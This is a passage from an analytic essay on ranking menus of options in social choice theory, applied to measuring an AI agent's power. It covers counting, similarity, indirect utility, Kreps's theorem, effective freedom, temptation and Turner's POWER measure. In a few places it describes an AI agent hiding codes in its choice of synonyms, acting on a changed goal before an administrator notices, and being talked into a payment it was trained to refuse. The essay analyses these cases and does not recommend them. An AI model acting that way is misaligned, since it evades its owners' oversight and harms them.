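Counting options fails when they vary continuously. Suppose one robot arm can stop anywhere between 0 and 1 metre from its base, and another can stop anywhere between 0 and 2 metres. Both arms have infinitely many options, and they have equally many, because doubling each of the first arm's positions pairs it with exactly one of the second's, with none left over. Counting therefore ranks the arms equally, although the second can stop everywhere the first can and at other positions too.

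*On ranking opportunity sets in economic environments* (Pattanaik and Xu, 2000) proposes alternative axioms for ranking menus when each option is a bundle of goods, such as two apples and half a litre of milk. A menu is then a region in a space with one axis for each good. The regions are compact, which means they are bounded and include their own edges. Different lists of axioms lead to different ways of representing the ranking, so no single method replaces counting.

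One candidate is volume, or area if there are only two goods. Consider an agent with a fixed budget for computing time and storage. If it could buy at most a hours or b gigabytes, its menu is a triangle with an area of ab/2. For such menus, ranking by area follows from three conditions:

- Symmetry: swapping a and b leaves a menu's rank unchanged.
- Monotonicity: a menu that strictly contains another ranks above it.
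- Scaling: if we stretch the same axis of two menus by the same factor, their order stays the same.

By symmetry, the menu with a = 1 and b = 2 ties with the menu with a = 2 and b = 1. Doubling a and quadrupling b in both menus gives (2, 8) and (4, 4), which have the same area, and scaling implies that these also tie. In the same way, every triangle ties with the triangle of the same area that has a = b, and monotonicity ranks those triangles by size.

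Vannucci and Savaglio (2009), in *On the Volume-Ranking of Opportunity Sets in Economic Environments*, study volume for a much larger class of regions, including irregularly shaped budget sets. They find that only "quite unusual conditions" justify ranking freedom by volume, which may explain why welfare economists have paid so little attention to this approach.

If we measure power by volume, an agent that can buy up to 1,000 hours of computing time but no storage ties with an agent that can buy nothing, because its menu has no area. Volume also depends on how we describe the options. We don't have to choose how finely to divide continuous options, but we still have to choose a scale, and that choice can change the ranking. Suppose two self-driving vans have to travel 100 kilometres. Van A can go at any constant speed from 25 to 50 kilometres an hour, and van B at any constant speed from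 50 to 100. Van B has the wider range of speeds, but van A has the wider range of journey times, because its journey can take anything from two to four hours and van B's only from one to two.

### Does similarity bring preferences back?

Many people want a measure of freedom or power that doesn't depend on preferences, and they may object that similarity itself depends on them. A red car and a blue car are nearly the same option only to people who don't care about colour. If "similar" means that any reasonable person would be indifferent between two options, then the diversity rankings depend on preferences too. Nehring and Puppe say that one can also interpret their attributes in terms of option value, in which case the weights would depend on what somebody might come to want.

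But similarity differs from indifference. Someone may be indifferent between a week by the sea and a week in the mountains, although the two are very different, and care a great deal about the difference between an edible mushroom and a poisonous one that looks the same. Bervoets and Gravel treat similarity and indifference separately in another version of their ranking, which first uses a set of reasonable preferences to select the options that someone might choose, and then compares those options by their dissimilarity.

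Bossert and colleagues think similarity can rest on objective judgement or social norms rather than individual opinion. For example, we can judge whether two political parties are similar by comparing their policies on tax, education, the environment and defence. This is a good reply to the claim that similarity depends on each chooser's tastes, but someone still has to decide which issues to include and how much each one counts.

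A purely physical measure, such as the amount of data changed, would avoid that decision but give bad results for the office agent. A payment could count as a smaller change than converting a report from PDF to plain text, because the payment may change only a few digits in a bank's records, while the conversion can change most of the file.

Distinguishing options by their causal effects is more promising. A payment affects what the company can buy next week, and a file format usually doesn't. This test can also show when apparently trivial differences matter. If another program reads the agent's reports, the agent can send it any three-digit code by choosing between two synonyms in ten places, because those choices give 1,024 combinations and there are 1,000 codes.

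An administrator could therefore list the things that matter, such as the account balance, the contents of the database and who has read the confidential files, and count two results as similar if they affect everything on the list in the same way. This works even if the agent's preferences are unknown. But the list still reflects what the administrator cares about. A client with different software for each file format might add the format to the list. The three reports in P would then no longer count as similar, and P would again rank above Q under Pattanaik and Xu's similarity rule.

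## Ranking menus by a known preference or by what is worth choosing

A list of the things an administrator cares about brings preferences into a ranking indirectly. Economists usually start from the chooser's preferences. If these are known, we can use the indirect utility ranking, on which A ≿ B exactly when the best option in A is at least as good as the best option in B.

Suppose the office agent likes sending payments best, then Word files, then PDFs and then plain text. The best option in P is the Word file and the best in Q is the payment, so Q ranks above P.

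This ranking assumes that the agent knows its preferences and makes the choice itself. Foster contrasts this with cases where chance or a mortal enemy picks from the menu. An extra option can make the menu worse in those cases, because chance may pick it and the enemy will pick it if it is the worst. An owner who fears that attackers could take over an agent has a similar reason to judge the agent's menu by its worst option.

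### Why only the best option counts

Three conditions are enough to derive indirect utility:

- Extension: {x} ≿ {y} if and only if x is at least as good as y. This takes the place of anonymity.
- Monotonicity: adding an option never lowers a menu's rank.
- Composition: if A ≿ B and A ≿ D, then A ≿ B ∪ D. A menu that is at least as good as each of two others is at least as good as their union.

Composition is the characteristic axiom of ranking menus by their best option. It requires that a menu ranking at least as high as each of two others also rank at least as high as their union. This holds when only the best option matters, because combining two menus adds nothing better than the best option already in one of them. The counting rule violates composition, because {payment} ties with {Word file} and with {PDF} but ranks below {Word file, PDF}.

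The proof shows that every menu ties with its best option alone. For P, it goes as follows:

1. By extension, {Word file} ≿ {PDF} and {Word file} ≿ {plain text}.
2. By composition, {Word file} ≿ {PDF, plain text}. Since {Word file} also offers at least as much as itself, composition gives {Word file} ≿ P.
3. By monotonicity, P ≿ {Word file}. So P ∼ {Word file}.

In the same way, Q ∼ {payment}. Extension ranks {payment} above {Word file}, so Q ≻ P by transitivity. The same steps work for any two menus. Foster's own theorem assumes monotonicity only for adding a second option to a single one, and extends it to larger menus using the half of independence that covers adding options.

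Unchosen options therefore do not affect a menu's ranking. For this agent, deleting the PDF from Q would leave Q's ranking the same, and so would adding a thousand more file formats.

The preference doesn't have to be given in advance. Barberà and colleagues report that David Kreps used a single axiom: if A ≿ B, then A ∼ A ∪ B. Any complete ranking that satisfies this axiom is the indirect utility ranking for some preference, and we can find that preference from how the ranking orders single-option menus.

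### Combining quality and quantity

Indirect utility gives no credit for the wide range of occupations from which Jill might choose civil engineering. Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (1994) studied several rankings that give some credit for other options without ignoring quality:

- Quality first: compare the best options, and break ties by the number of options.
- Quantity first: compare the number of options, and break ties by the best option.
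- Quality and quantity: A ≿ B only if A's best option is at least as good as B's and A has at least as many options.
- Leximax: compare the best options, then the second-best if those tie, and so on. If one menu runs out of options before there is a difference, the larger menu ranks higher.

Sen's dominance ranking also compares menus option by option, with A ≿ B if we can pair each option in B with a different option in A that is at least as good. Equivalently, A's best option must be at least as good as B's best, A's second-best at least as good as B's second-best, and so on through all of B's options.

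Two more menus show how these rankings differ for the same agent, which likes payments best. Menu M is {payment, Word file}, and menu N is {payment, PDF, plain text}.

| Ranking | P and Q | M and N |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect utility | Q higher | Tie |
| Quality first | Q higher | N higher |
| Quantity first | P higher | N higher |
| Quality and quantity | Unranked | N higher |
| Leximax | Q higher | M higher |
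| Sen's dominance | Unranked | Unranked |

Leximax puts M above N because the best options tie and a Word file is better than a PDF. It then stops, so the plain text in N makes no difference. Sen's ranking also compares the third options. M has the better second option but no third option, so neither menu dominates the other.

Sen's ranking never contradicts leximax, but it leaves some pairs of menus unranked. With a strict preference over the office agent's four results, it leaves 10 of the 105 pairs unranked, while set inclusion leaves 55. Foster reports that with five options, Sen's ranking leaves about 15% of pairs unranked.

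A ranking can also trade off a menu's quality against its number of options. Foster defines a menu's quality as the number of options, out of all possible options, that its best option beats or equals, counting itself. P has a quality of 3 and three options, and Q has a quality of 4 and two options, so with equal weights they both score 6. If quality counts double, Q scores 10 and P scores 9. The axioms for such rankings don't determine the weights.

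All these combined rankings satisfy strict monotonicity, so adding even a terrible option raises a menu's rank. Potoms and Lauwers (2012), in *Ranking opportunity sets, indirect utility and indifferences*, consider a menu of twelve equally good options and add a thirteenth, which is being "beheaded at dawn". They quote Pattanaik and Xu's view that even libertarians who value freedom for its own sake would not normally call this an increase in freedom.

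Their own rule compares the best option in each menu and breaks ties by counting how many best options each menu has. Adding beheading to a menu then doesn't raise its rank, but losing one of the twelve good options lowers it. If no two options are equally good, every menu has only one best option, so the rule ranks menus just as indirect utility does and gives no extra credit for choice.

### Why respect for preference and a value for choice collide

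Sen suggested using preferences to supplement a ranking by freedom of choice. In *Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice*, Gravel (1994) finds that doing so rarely produces a transitive ranking.

The difficulty appears with three of the menus above. Suppose a larger menu always ranks above any menu inside it, because choice has a value of its own. When neither menu contains the other, suppose we go by the best option. For the agent that likes payments best:

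1. N contains everything in Q = {payment, PDF} and also plain text, so N ≻ Q.
2. Neither N nor M contains the other, and the best option in both is the payment, so N ∼ M.
3. Neither M nor Q contains the other, and again the best option in both is the payment, so M ∼ Q.

By transitivity, steps 2 and 3 imply N ∼ Q, which contradicts step 1. The plain text should add something to Q, but the comparisons with M give it no weight.

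Gravel shows that the combined ranking is transitive only if the agent's preferences already agree with the freedom ranking. In this example, every larger menu would have to contain something the agent likes better than anything in the smaller one, so more choice would be valuable only as a means of getting something better. In *Ranking opportunity sets on the basis of their freedom of choice*, Gravel (1998) extends the problem to preferences over both the menu and the option chosen from it, and again finds that the ranking cannot give choice an intrinsic value.

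Barberà and colleagues think the contradiction is less serious than it looks, because Gravel assumes that one menu offers more freedom than another only if the first contains the second. The quality-first ranking avoids the contradiction. It ranks M and Q equally and N above both, because all three have the same best option but N has more options. However, this requires comparing the amount of choice in M and Q, though neither contains the other. That takes a method such as counting, which brings its own difficulties.

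### Options worth choosing

Peter Jones and Robert Sugden (1982) also let preferences decide which options matter, but they use the preferences that a reasonable person might have in the agent's position rather than the agent's own. An option is significant in a menu if at least one such person would strictly prefer it to everything else there. Hopping home is not significant if walking is available, whatever Sen himself prefers.

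Jones and Sugden proved that anonymity, which ranks all single-option menus equally, conflicts with two requirements that seem natural. Adding a significant option should raise a menu's rank, and adding an insignificant one should leave the rank unchanged. If every reasonable person prefers walking to hopping, then {walk, hop} ≻ {hop}, because walking is significant. By anonymity, {hop} ∼ {walk}. But hopping is insignificant once walking is available, so {walk} ∼ {walk, hop}. Together, these rankings place {walk, hop} above itself.

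Sugden blamed the requirement that significant options always add something, at least if choice matters because it exercises a person's judgement. Choosing among three closely matched options can take a lot of thought, but adding a fourth that is obviously better than all of them leaves little to think about.

Pattanaik and Xu also use reasonable preferences in *On Preference and Freedom* (1998). One of their rules counts the options on a menu that are best for at least one reasonable preference. If every reasonable preference ranks walking above hopping, then {walk}, {hop} and {walk, hop} each score one, so by this rule a person who can only hop gains nothing from permission to walk.

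Their other rule compares two menus by counting the options left after discarding any that every reasonable person would reject in favor of something on the other menu. Comparing {hop} with {walk} eliminates hopping, so {walk} ranks higher, with one option left to none. This is the result Sen wanted, but the rule violates anonymity for single-option menus.

In *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, Puppe and Xu use the ranking of menus itself to define which options are essential. An option is essential in a menu if removing it lowers the menu's rank. To compare menus A and B, they find the essential options in A ∪ B, and A ≿ B if A contains at least as many of them as B. Their axioms require, among other things, that an option essential in a menu is also essential in any subset of that menu that contains it, and that inessential options do not affect comparisons.

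If every option is essential in every menu, this is the counting rule. If every menu has exactly one essential option, it is the indirect utility ranking for some preference. What lies between these extremes often fails to be a ranking at all, because it can go round in a circle. An adaptation of Puppe and Xu's example shows this. Suppose the office agent could also file a report in all three formats at once, and that every reasonable person prefers this to any single format. Paying one supplier and paying another are further options, each of which is best for somebody. The rule then gives three results:

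- P beats {pay supplier 1, pay supplier 2} by three essential options to two.
- {pay supplier 1, pay supplier 2} beats {all three formats} by two to one.
- {all three formats} beats P by one to none, because nobody would choose a single format when all three are available together.

Pattanaik and Xu's second rule produces the same cycle. Puppe and Xu prove that their own rule is transitive only if the essential options in every menu are the best ones according to a single preference, which may treat some options as equally good. The rule then counts how many of the best options in A ∪ B belong to each menu. Potoms and Lauwers (2013), in *Ranking opportunity sets, averaging versus preference for freedom*, define the same rule directly, and it gives the same order as their earlier rule for the menu with the beheading option. The rule reduces to counting options when the preference treats them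 all as equally good, and to indirect utility when it never treats two as equally good.

Ranking menus by reasonable preferences can understate an AI agent's power. If no reasonable person in the agent's position would want to erase the company's database, permission to erase it adds no power when the menu already offers something better to do. But an administrator worries about this permission because the agent might have a goal that no reasonable person would have.

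### Can an agent's power depend on its own goals?

Using the agent's actual goals has a similar drawback. An agent that wants payments gets more from Q than from P. A second agent likes Word files best, then PDFs, then plain text, then payments. It gets more from P, and leximax and Sen's ranking also place P above Q. If this second agent is allowed all four results and then loses its permission to send payments, it can no longer move money, but its indirect utility stays the same because it can still produce a Word file.

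Braham and Holler (2005), in *The Impossibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, argue for ignoring preferences because they define power as a generic ability, "the ability to affect outcomes". They compare power to solubility or flammability, which a substance has even if nobody ever wets or lights it. On this view, the two office agents are equally powerful if they have the same permissions.

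The result is different under Dowding's definition, quoted in *power and luck*, which keeps the actor's own wishes fixed and measures how likely it is to get what it wants as other people's preferences vary. Suppose a finance officer has to approve payments, and would do so under half of the officer's possible preferences. An agent that wants to send a payment then has a power of 1/2, and one that wants a Word file has a power of 1. The agent with the more modest wish is therefore more powerful by this measure, even if the two have identical permissions.

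Another problem, which the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has pointed out, is that if power means the ability to achieve one's own ends, it is trivially true that power is useful to every agent. Saying that agents have a reason to seek power then only means that they have a reason to seek whatever helps them get what they want, which might be access to payments for one agent and a Word licence for another. We can't infer from this whether either agent will try to acquire money or computing resources, or to avoid being shut down. To make an interesting prediction, we need a definition of power that doesn't refer to the agent's own ends, and an argument that agents with many different ends would want power in that sense.

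In *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, a reply to Braham and Holler, Stefan Napel and Mika Widgrén accept that power concerns outcomes and not the utility attached to them. They criticize Bernard Steunenberg, Dieter Schmidtchen and Christian Koboldt for interpreting average utility as power in the index they proposed in 1999. Schmidtchen and Steunenberg return to this index, which combines players' preferences and strategies with the decision rules, in *On the Possibility of a Preference-based Power Index* (2011).

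Napel and Widgrén want to use preferences differently, to work out which outcomes are available at all. What one person can bring about depends on how others act, and others respond to what they think that person wants. One of their examples is Muammar Gaddafi, whose oil money bought more or less depending on what other governments thought he would do with imported engineering parts and chemicals.

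The same could happen to the office agents. Suppose both start with menu Q, and the administrator discovers that one of them wants to send payments. The administrator blocks that agent's payments but not the other's, since the other only wants to produce documents. Now only the agent that doesn't want to send payments can send them. The first agent's goals have reduced its power by leading the administrator to remove payments from its menu.

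This is a good argument for considering an agent's goals when listing its options, but it doesn't require us to rank the resulting menus by those goals. Napel and Widgrén themselves agree that once strategic behaviour has determined a menu, we can measure the power it gives without considering preferences.

Napel and Widgrén are more doubtful about options that an agent could use only by surprise. For example, if the agent that likes Word files came to want payments, it could send one before the administrator noticed the change. They think counting such moves is often a mistake, because in many political settings other players would have anticipated them. This argument is weaker for AI agents, because their goals may be hard to observe.

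It can also be unclear whether an agent is unable to do something or just unwilling. Braham and Holler would remove an option from a person's menu if a phobia rules it out, but not if the person merely dislikes it. Napel and Widgrén object that there is no sharp line between strong dislike and phobia. For example, a claustrophobic person and a determined dieter may both take the stairs instead of the elevator every time.

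A language model trained to refuse all payment requests is a similar case. If it has access to the account and a cleverly worded request could still get it to pay, an administrator should count the payment as part of its menu. Without access to the account, no wording could make it pay.

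## Ranking menus when preferences are uncertain

To rank menus by indirect utility, we have to know the chooser's preference. We don't know it for Jill, who by tomorrow may want to be an engineer or a teacher, or for an AI agent whose goal nobody can observe. In such cases, we have to consider several possible preferences at once.

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, started from a ranking of menus and asked when some list of possible preferences could explain it. We could also start from a list of possible preferences and work out a ranking of menus.

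### Kreps's theorem

Kreps considers complete and transitive rankings of menus from a finite set of options. He assumes monotonicity and a second axiom, which we can call redundancy. Under redundancy, if adding menu B to menu A gains nothing, then adding B to any menu that contains A gains nothing either. In symbols, if A ∼ A ∪ B, then A ∪ C ∼ A ∪ B ∪ C for every menu C.

Redundancy makes sense if options matter only because the chooser may come to want them. Tax collecting adds nothing to {engineering}, because Jill will never prefer it to engineering. If her menu also includes teaching, she still has engineering, so tax collecting still adds nothing.

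By the theorem, a ranking satisfies both axioms if and only if there is a set S of possible tastes, with a utility function U(·, s) for each taste s, such that menus rank by

V(A) = the sum, over all tastes s in S, of the highest U(a, s) among the options a in A.

It is as if the chooser will learn her taste before she picks, and for now gives every taste equal weight.

Counting and indirect utility both satisfy the axioms, but Pattanaik and Xu's rule of counting kinds does not. Suppose again that Word files are similar to both PDFs and plain text, but that PDFs are not similar to plain text. Then adding a PDF to {Word file} leaves the number of kinds at one, but adding a PDF to {Word file, plain text} raises it from one to two. No list of tastes could produce this ranking, so the rule does not measure the value of keeping options open.

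Jill's case illustrates the proof. Suppose she ranks {engineering} and {teaching} equally, {tax collecting} below both, and {engineering, teaching} above both. Suppose also that adding tax collecting never improves a menu that already includes engineering or teaching.

1. Enlarge each menu by including every option that would add nothing to it. For example, {engineering} becomes {engineering, tax collecting}, and {tax collecting} stays as it is. By redundancy, options that add nothing separately also add nothing together, so every menu ties with its enlarged version.
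2. For each enlarged menu except the full set, create a taste that gives 0 to the options inside it and 1 to those outside. Jill gets three tastes: one wants only teaching, one wants only engineering, and one is happy with anything but tax collecting.
3. Give each taste a weight. A menu fails to satisfy a taste exactly when all its options lie inside the corresponding enlarged menu. Starting with the highest-ranked menus and working down, choose weights so that tied menus miss the same total weight and lower-ranked menus miss more.

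Step 3 always works because the weight of each new taste affects only the menus that share its enlarged version and menus ranked below them, so we can set it without changing the scores of higher-ranked menus. For Jill, weights of 1 are enough, giving {engineering, teaching} a score of 3, {engineering} and {teaching} a score of 2 each, and {tax collecting} a score of 0. Multiplying each taste's utilities by its weight then gives Kreps's formula.

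Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique (2022), in *A Mathematical Theory of Classifiers*, study the enlarging step in general, as an example of a closure operator. They measure a ranking's complexity by the number of simple tastes needed to reproduce it. Nehring (1999) gives a simple proof of Kreps's theorem using Möbius inversion, a technique for finding weights from the totals they must add up to.

The tastes in this proof work just like the attributes in Nehring and Puppe's measure of diversity, since a menu gets the full weight of a taste if at least one option on the menu satisfies it. Any ranking that satisfies Kreps's axioms therefore has an attribute representation.

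### Which tastes, and how likely?

The theorem does not tell us what the chooser's possible tastes actually are. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, illustrate this with the counting rule for three options. Taking the options to be the three report formats, here are two lists of tastes that both produce it:

| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | t₁ | t₂ | t₃ |
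|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Word file | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Plain text | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Menus of one, two and three formats score 4, 5 and 6 with the s tastes, and 3, 5 and 6 with the t tastes. The two lists have no taste in common, since every s taste has a tie between two formats and no t taste does. We could also combine the lists and still rank menus by their number of formats, so we can't infer how uncertain the chooser is from the number of tastes.

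Dekel and colleagues propose to solve this problem by letting menus include lotteries. For example, a menu might contain a PDF and a coin toss between a Word file and plain text, and we could add a second coin toss, between a PDF and a Word file. With the s tastes, the menu scores 5 before and after, because no s taste strictly prefers the new toss to the existing options. With the t tastes, the score rises from 4.5 to 5, because t₂ values the new toss at 1.5 and the other two options at 1. We can therefore tell from a person's ranking of these two menus that at least one of the lists of tastes is wrong.

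Dekel and colleagues prove that if the value of a lottery under each taste is its expected utility, a ranking of menus of lotteries can come from only one finite list of tastes. Such a list exists under weak conditions, mainly that the chooser doesn't care about being allowed to pick at random from the menu. One chooser is more uncertain than another if they care about every addition to a menu that the other cares about. By the theorem, the more uncertain chooser has every taste on the other's list and possibly more.

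We also need an independence axiom for lotteries to add up the tastes as Kreps does. If menu A ranks above menu B, then mixing each with the same third menu in the same proportions must preserve the order. In a 2007 corrigendum, Dekel, Lipman and colleagues showed that the original axioms were not quite enough for this result and added a stronger continuity condition, but rankings that satisfy monotonicity don't need it.

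Even choices among menus of lotteries do not reveal how likely the chooser thinks each taste is, because halving the probability of a taste and doubling its utilities leaves its contribution to every menu's score unchanged. Dekel and colleagues suggest including something whose value doesn't depend on taste. For example, a diner may not know what she will feel like eating in three months but may know how much she will care about money, so money can serve as a common unit for comparing tastes. *Conditional Preference for Flexibility* (Sadowski 2009) instead lets choices among menus depend on outside information. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) follows earlier work by David Ahn and Todd Sarver in adding data on what people later choose from their menus.

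All these methods infer tastes from the chooser's own ranking of menus. The office agent's administrator has no such ranking, so they have to supply both the list of possible goals and their weights.

### Effective freedom

Foster starts with a list of possible preferences and no probabilities. On his effective freedom ranking, menu A ranks at least as high as menu B (A ≿ B) if and only if, for every preference on the list, the best option in A is at least as good as the best option in B. The best option in a menu can differ from one preference to the next.

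This ranking satisfies monotonicity and the adding half of independence, but it is usually partial. If Jill may prefer either engineering or teaching, {engineering} and {teaching} are unranked relative to each other, and {engineering, teaching} ranks above both.

Foster illustrates the ranking with Kamala, a fan of Bollywood films. When she is in the mood for dancing, a film's utility is its number of dance scenes minus its number of fight scenes. When she is in the mood for fighting, it is the reverse.

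| | Dance mood | Fight mood |
|---|---|---|
| Dance film | 5 | −5 |
| Balanced film | 0 | 0 |
| Fight film | −3 | 3 |

Kamala's two preferences rank the films in opposite orders, so no film is better than another in both moods. Effective freedom still ranks many of the menus. {dance film, fight film} ranks above {balanced film}, because whichever mood Kamala is in, it contains a film she prefers to the balanced one. Adding the balanced film to {dance film, fight film} makes no difference, since she would never choose it from that menu. But {dance film, balanced film} and {balanced film, fight film} are unranked, because each is better in one mood.

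Kenneth Arrow wanted a complete ranking, because he thought that the concept of freedom would otherwise have no practical meaning. His measure is expected indirect utility, which multiplies the utility of the best option under each preference by the probability of that preference, and adds up the results. If both of Kamala's moods are equally likely, the scores are:

- Any one film: 0
- {balanced film, fight film}: (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5
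- {dance film, balanced film}: (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5
- {dance film, fight film}, with or without the balanced film: (5 + 3)/2 = 4

These scores violate even the adding half of independence, which effective freedom satisfies. {dance film} and {fight film} tie at 0, but when the balanced film is added to both, the first menu scores 2.5 and the second 1.5. On its own, the dance film's 5 in one mood is cancelled out by its −5 in the other. Once the balanced film is available, Kamala no longer has to watch the dance film in the wrong mood, so only the 5 matters. An option's expected utility on its own therefore doesn't determine how much it adds to a menu.

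The scores also violate composition, the characteristic axiom of indirect utility. The menu {balanced film} ties with {dance film} and with {fight film}, but ranks well below {dance film, fight film}.

This ranking is complete, but it can now depend on the probabilities of the moods. {dance film, balanced film} ranks above {balanced film, fight film} only if the probability of a dance mood is greater than 3/8. The ranking can also depend on the scale of the utilities in each mood. If we double Kamala's utilities in the fight mood, she would make the same choices as before, but {balanced film, fight film} scores 3 and ranks above {dance film, balanced film}, which still scores 2.5.

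Foster shows that effective freedom ranks two menus exactly when expected indirect utility ranks them the same way for all probabilities over preferences. Someone with only a rough idea of the probabilities could use a range of them and rank one menu above another only if that ranking holds across the whole range.

Both measures assume that Kamala will know her mood when she chooses a film. If she has to book in advance, {dance film, fight film} is worth no more to her on average than {balanced film}. Foster reports an example from Sen in which a cautious person would then want the balanced film, because its worst result is 0 and the other films' worst results are −5 and −3. The measures' assumption is reasonable for an AI agent with a fixed but hidden goal, since only the observer is uncertain and the agent can act on its goal from the start. It is less reasonable for an assistant that must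 act before finding out what its user wants.

### When the possible preferences amount to counting

Effective freedom reduces to the indirect utility ranking when only one preference is possible. If every ordering of the options is possible, it reduces to set inclusion, so menu A ranks at least as high as menu B only if A contains every option in B. This is because any option in B that A lacks might be the one the chooser wants most.

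Foster also completes the ranking without using probabilities. He adds to each menu every option that, under each possible preference, is no better than something already there, much as in the proof of Kreps's theorem. He then counts the options in the enlarged menu. If there is only one possible preference, this gives the same ranking as indirect utility. If all orderings are possible, no menu grows, and the result is the counting rule.

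Expected indirect utility can also rank menus by counting their options. The simplest example uses Kreps's formula with one taste for each option, which gives that option a utility of 1 and every other option 0. A menu then gets 1 from each taste whose favourite it contains and 0 from the rest, so its score is its number of options. If the tastes have different weights, the score is a weighted count.

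This justifies counting without relying on anonymity, but the assumptions are strong. They imply that the office agent is as likely to want a Word file as a payment, and that if it wants a Word file, a PDF is worth nothing to it.

In another of Foster's examples, all preferences are equally likely and an option's utility is the number of options, including itself, that it is at least as good as. Menus of the same size have the same score by symmetry, and larger menus score higher. With four options and no ties in the preferences, P scores 3.75 and Q about 3.33. Foster thinks the example shows how unrealistic the assumptions behind counting options are.

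We can now compare P and Q for an agent with an unknown goal. Suppose the utility of each result is independent of the others and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n options has a utility of at most t only if all n do, which has probability tⁿ. The expected utility of the best option is therefore the area under 1 − tⁿ between 0 and 1, which is n/(n + 1). P scores 3/4 and Q scores 2/3, so P ranks higher, as it does when we count options.

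But an agent that wants to send a report may not care about the format. If the three formats always have the same utility as each other, the best option in P is no better than a single random draw, so P scores 1/2. Q still scores 2/3, because it contains one report format and the payment. Q now ranks above P, although each menu has the same number of options as before and each option has the same range of possible utilities.

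Effective freedom agrees with the second result. If no possible preference distinguishes between the formats, Q always offers something at least as good as anything in P, and sometimes something better. If the utilities are independent, any ordering of the results is possible, so effective freedom does not rank P and Q.

In an intermediate case, the formats share one utility with probability c and otherwise have independent utilities. P then scores 3/4 − c/4, so it ranks above Q only if c is less than 1/3. The range of the payment's utility can also change the order. If all the utilities are independent but the payment's utility can be anywhere from 0 to k, with k at least 1, Q scores k/2 + 1/(6k) and ranks above P once k is greater than about 1.23.

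Preferences also give us a way to handle the problem of grain. If we divide the Word file into 1,024 wordings and give each an independent utility, P's score rises from 3/4 to more than 0.999, but it doesn't change if all the wordings share one utility. So we need to know how likely an agent is to care about the difference between two wordings, but we don't need to find the right way to divide up the options. The same issue arises with POWER, Turner and colleagues' measure, which averages over reward functions.

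### When a smaller menu is better

Kreps's formula never ranks a menu below one of its subsets, because adding options cannot lower the utility of the best one. But people sometimes prefer to have fewer options. *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) gives the example of a woman who decides in the morning where to have lunch. She would rather eat a vegetarian meal than a hamburger, but she knows that by lunchtime she will crave the hamburger. She may choose a vegetarian restaurant so that she won't have to resist it.

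Her ranking is {vegetarian} ≻ {vegetarian, hamburger} ≻ {hamburger}. With both on the menu, she eats the vegetarian meal but suffers from the temptation. Gul and Pesendorfer replace monotonicity with set betweenness:

- If A ≿ B, then A ≿ A ∪ B and A ∪ B ≿ B. Combining two menus gives a menu that is no better than the better one and no worse than the worse one.

Together with completeness, transitivity, continuity and the independence axiom for lotteries, this is equivalent to ranking menus by

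U(A) = the highest value of u(x) + v(x) in A − the highest value of v(y) in A.

Here u measures how good an option is when nothing else is available, and v measures how tempting it is. The chooser picks the option with the highest u + v. Self-control lowers her utility by the difference in v between the most tempting option and the one she picks.

For example, let the vegetarian meal have u = 4 and v = 0, and the hamburger u = 0 and v = 3. Then {vegetarian} scores 4 and {hamburger} scores 0. With both available, she picks the vegetarian meal, because its u + v is 4 and the hamburger's is 3, and the menu scores 4 − 3 = 1. If the hamburger had v = 5, she would give in, and having both would be no better than having only the hamburger.

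In an older model by Robert Strotz, a person's preferences change between morning and lunchtime. Removing the hamburger from the menu helps her morning self at the expense of her lunchtime self, so it is never a clear improvement. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, her preferences over menus and meals stay the same, and removing an unwanted temptation makes her clearly better off.

Set betweenness excludes some believable kinds of temptation. Dekel and colleagues imagine someone who wants a healthy snack but may crave something sweet or something salty, without knowing which. The menus {healthy, sweet} and {healthy, salty} each avoid temptation if the craving is for the snack they leave out. The combined menu includes the craved snack either way, so it can be worse than both, which set betweenness does not allow. *Temptation-Driven Preferences* argues that such cases may matter in applications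 and proposes other axioms in place of set betweenness.

Dekel and colleagues allow for this by giving some tastes a negative weight in the sum, so a menu loses value if it satisfies a craving the chooser would rather not have. They also mention two reasons other than temptation to prefer a smaller menu. Commitment may have a strategic advantage, and a large menu may be hard to think through, which can lead to mistakes. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* adds the reason that other people may judge the choice in hindsight.

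### Power and welfare

The lunch example is a good objection to monotonicity as an axiom about welfare. But like the dieter with cake on the menu, the woman can do more when the hamburger is available, even if resisting it takes effort.

The case is less clear if the temptation is overwhelming. If she could not choose the vegetarian meal with a hamburger in front of her, then her real menu is {hamburger} at a restaurant that serves both and {vegetarian} at the vegetarian restaurant. Neither menu contains the other, so monotonicity doesn't apply. If she could resist but never does, then the vegetarian meal is still on her menu.

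Strategic commitment is similar. Suppose a company removes its agent's ability to send payments, and blackmailers stop threatening it as a result. The company is better off, but the agent may also be able to achieve a result it could not before, such as a week of uninterrupted work. If so, its new menu is not a subset of the old one.

Monotonicity is therefore a reasonable axiom for power as long as the menu correctly describes what the agent can bring about, but it isn't sufficient. *A Measure of Decision Flexibility* (Shachter and Mandelbaum, 1996) proposes a way to compare plans in which a new alternative must never make a plan less flexible. It allows for uncertainty that the model has missed by magnifying the uncertainty already in the model, and then checking which plan a risk-averse person would prefer. If such a person is initially indifferent between a guaranteed sum of money and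 a plan with uncertain returns, the guaranteed sum counts as at least as flexible, even if it leaves no further choices and the plan leaves a hundred. This ranking has little to do with how much anyone can affect, though it may be sensible for an investor.

For an AI agent, we also have to ask whose welfare is at stake. In Gul and Pesendorfer's formula for overwhelming temptation, v determines the choice, with ties going to the option with the higher u, and u determines how good the result is. The same formula applies when an owner sets an agent's permissions, if v is the agent's utility and u is the owner's.

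Suppose an agent can initially produce only a PDF, which its owner values at 3. The owner values an unauthorised payment at −10. The owner doesn't know the agent's goal, so treats the agent's utilities for the two results as independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Being able to send payments raises the agent's expected indirect utility from 1/2 to 2/3. But the agent has a 1/2 chance of preferring the payment, so the owner's expected utility falls from 3 to (3 − 10)/2 = −3.5.

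## Average optimal value as a measure of an agent's power

Turner and colleagues propose a measure called POWER, which applies expected indirect utility to an agent that acts step by step in a Markov decision process. The possible preferences are reward functions, and the options are the futures that the agent's policies can produce.

### Two corrections to average value

Turner and colleagues call the record of discounted time spent in each state a visit distribution. With γ = 0.9, the office assistant has this menu of visit distributions in Idle:

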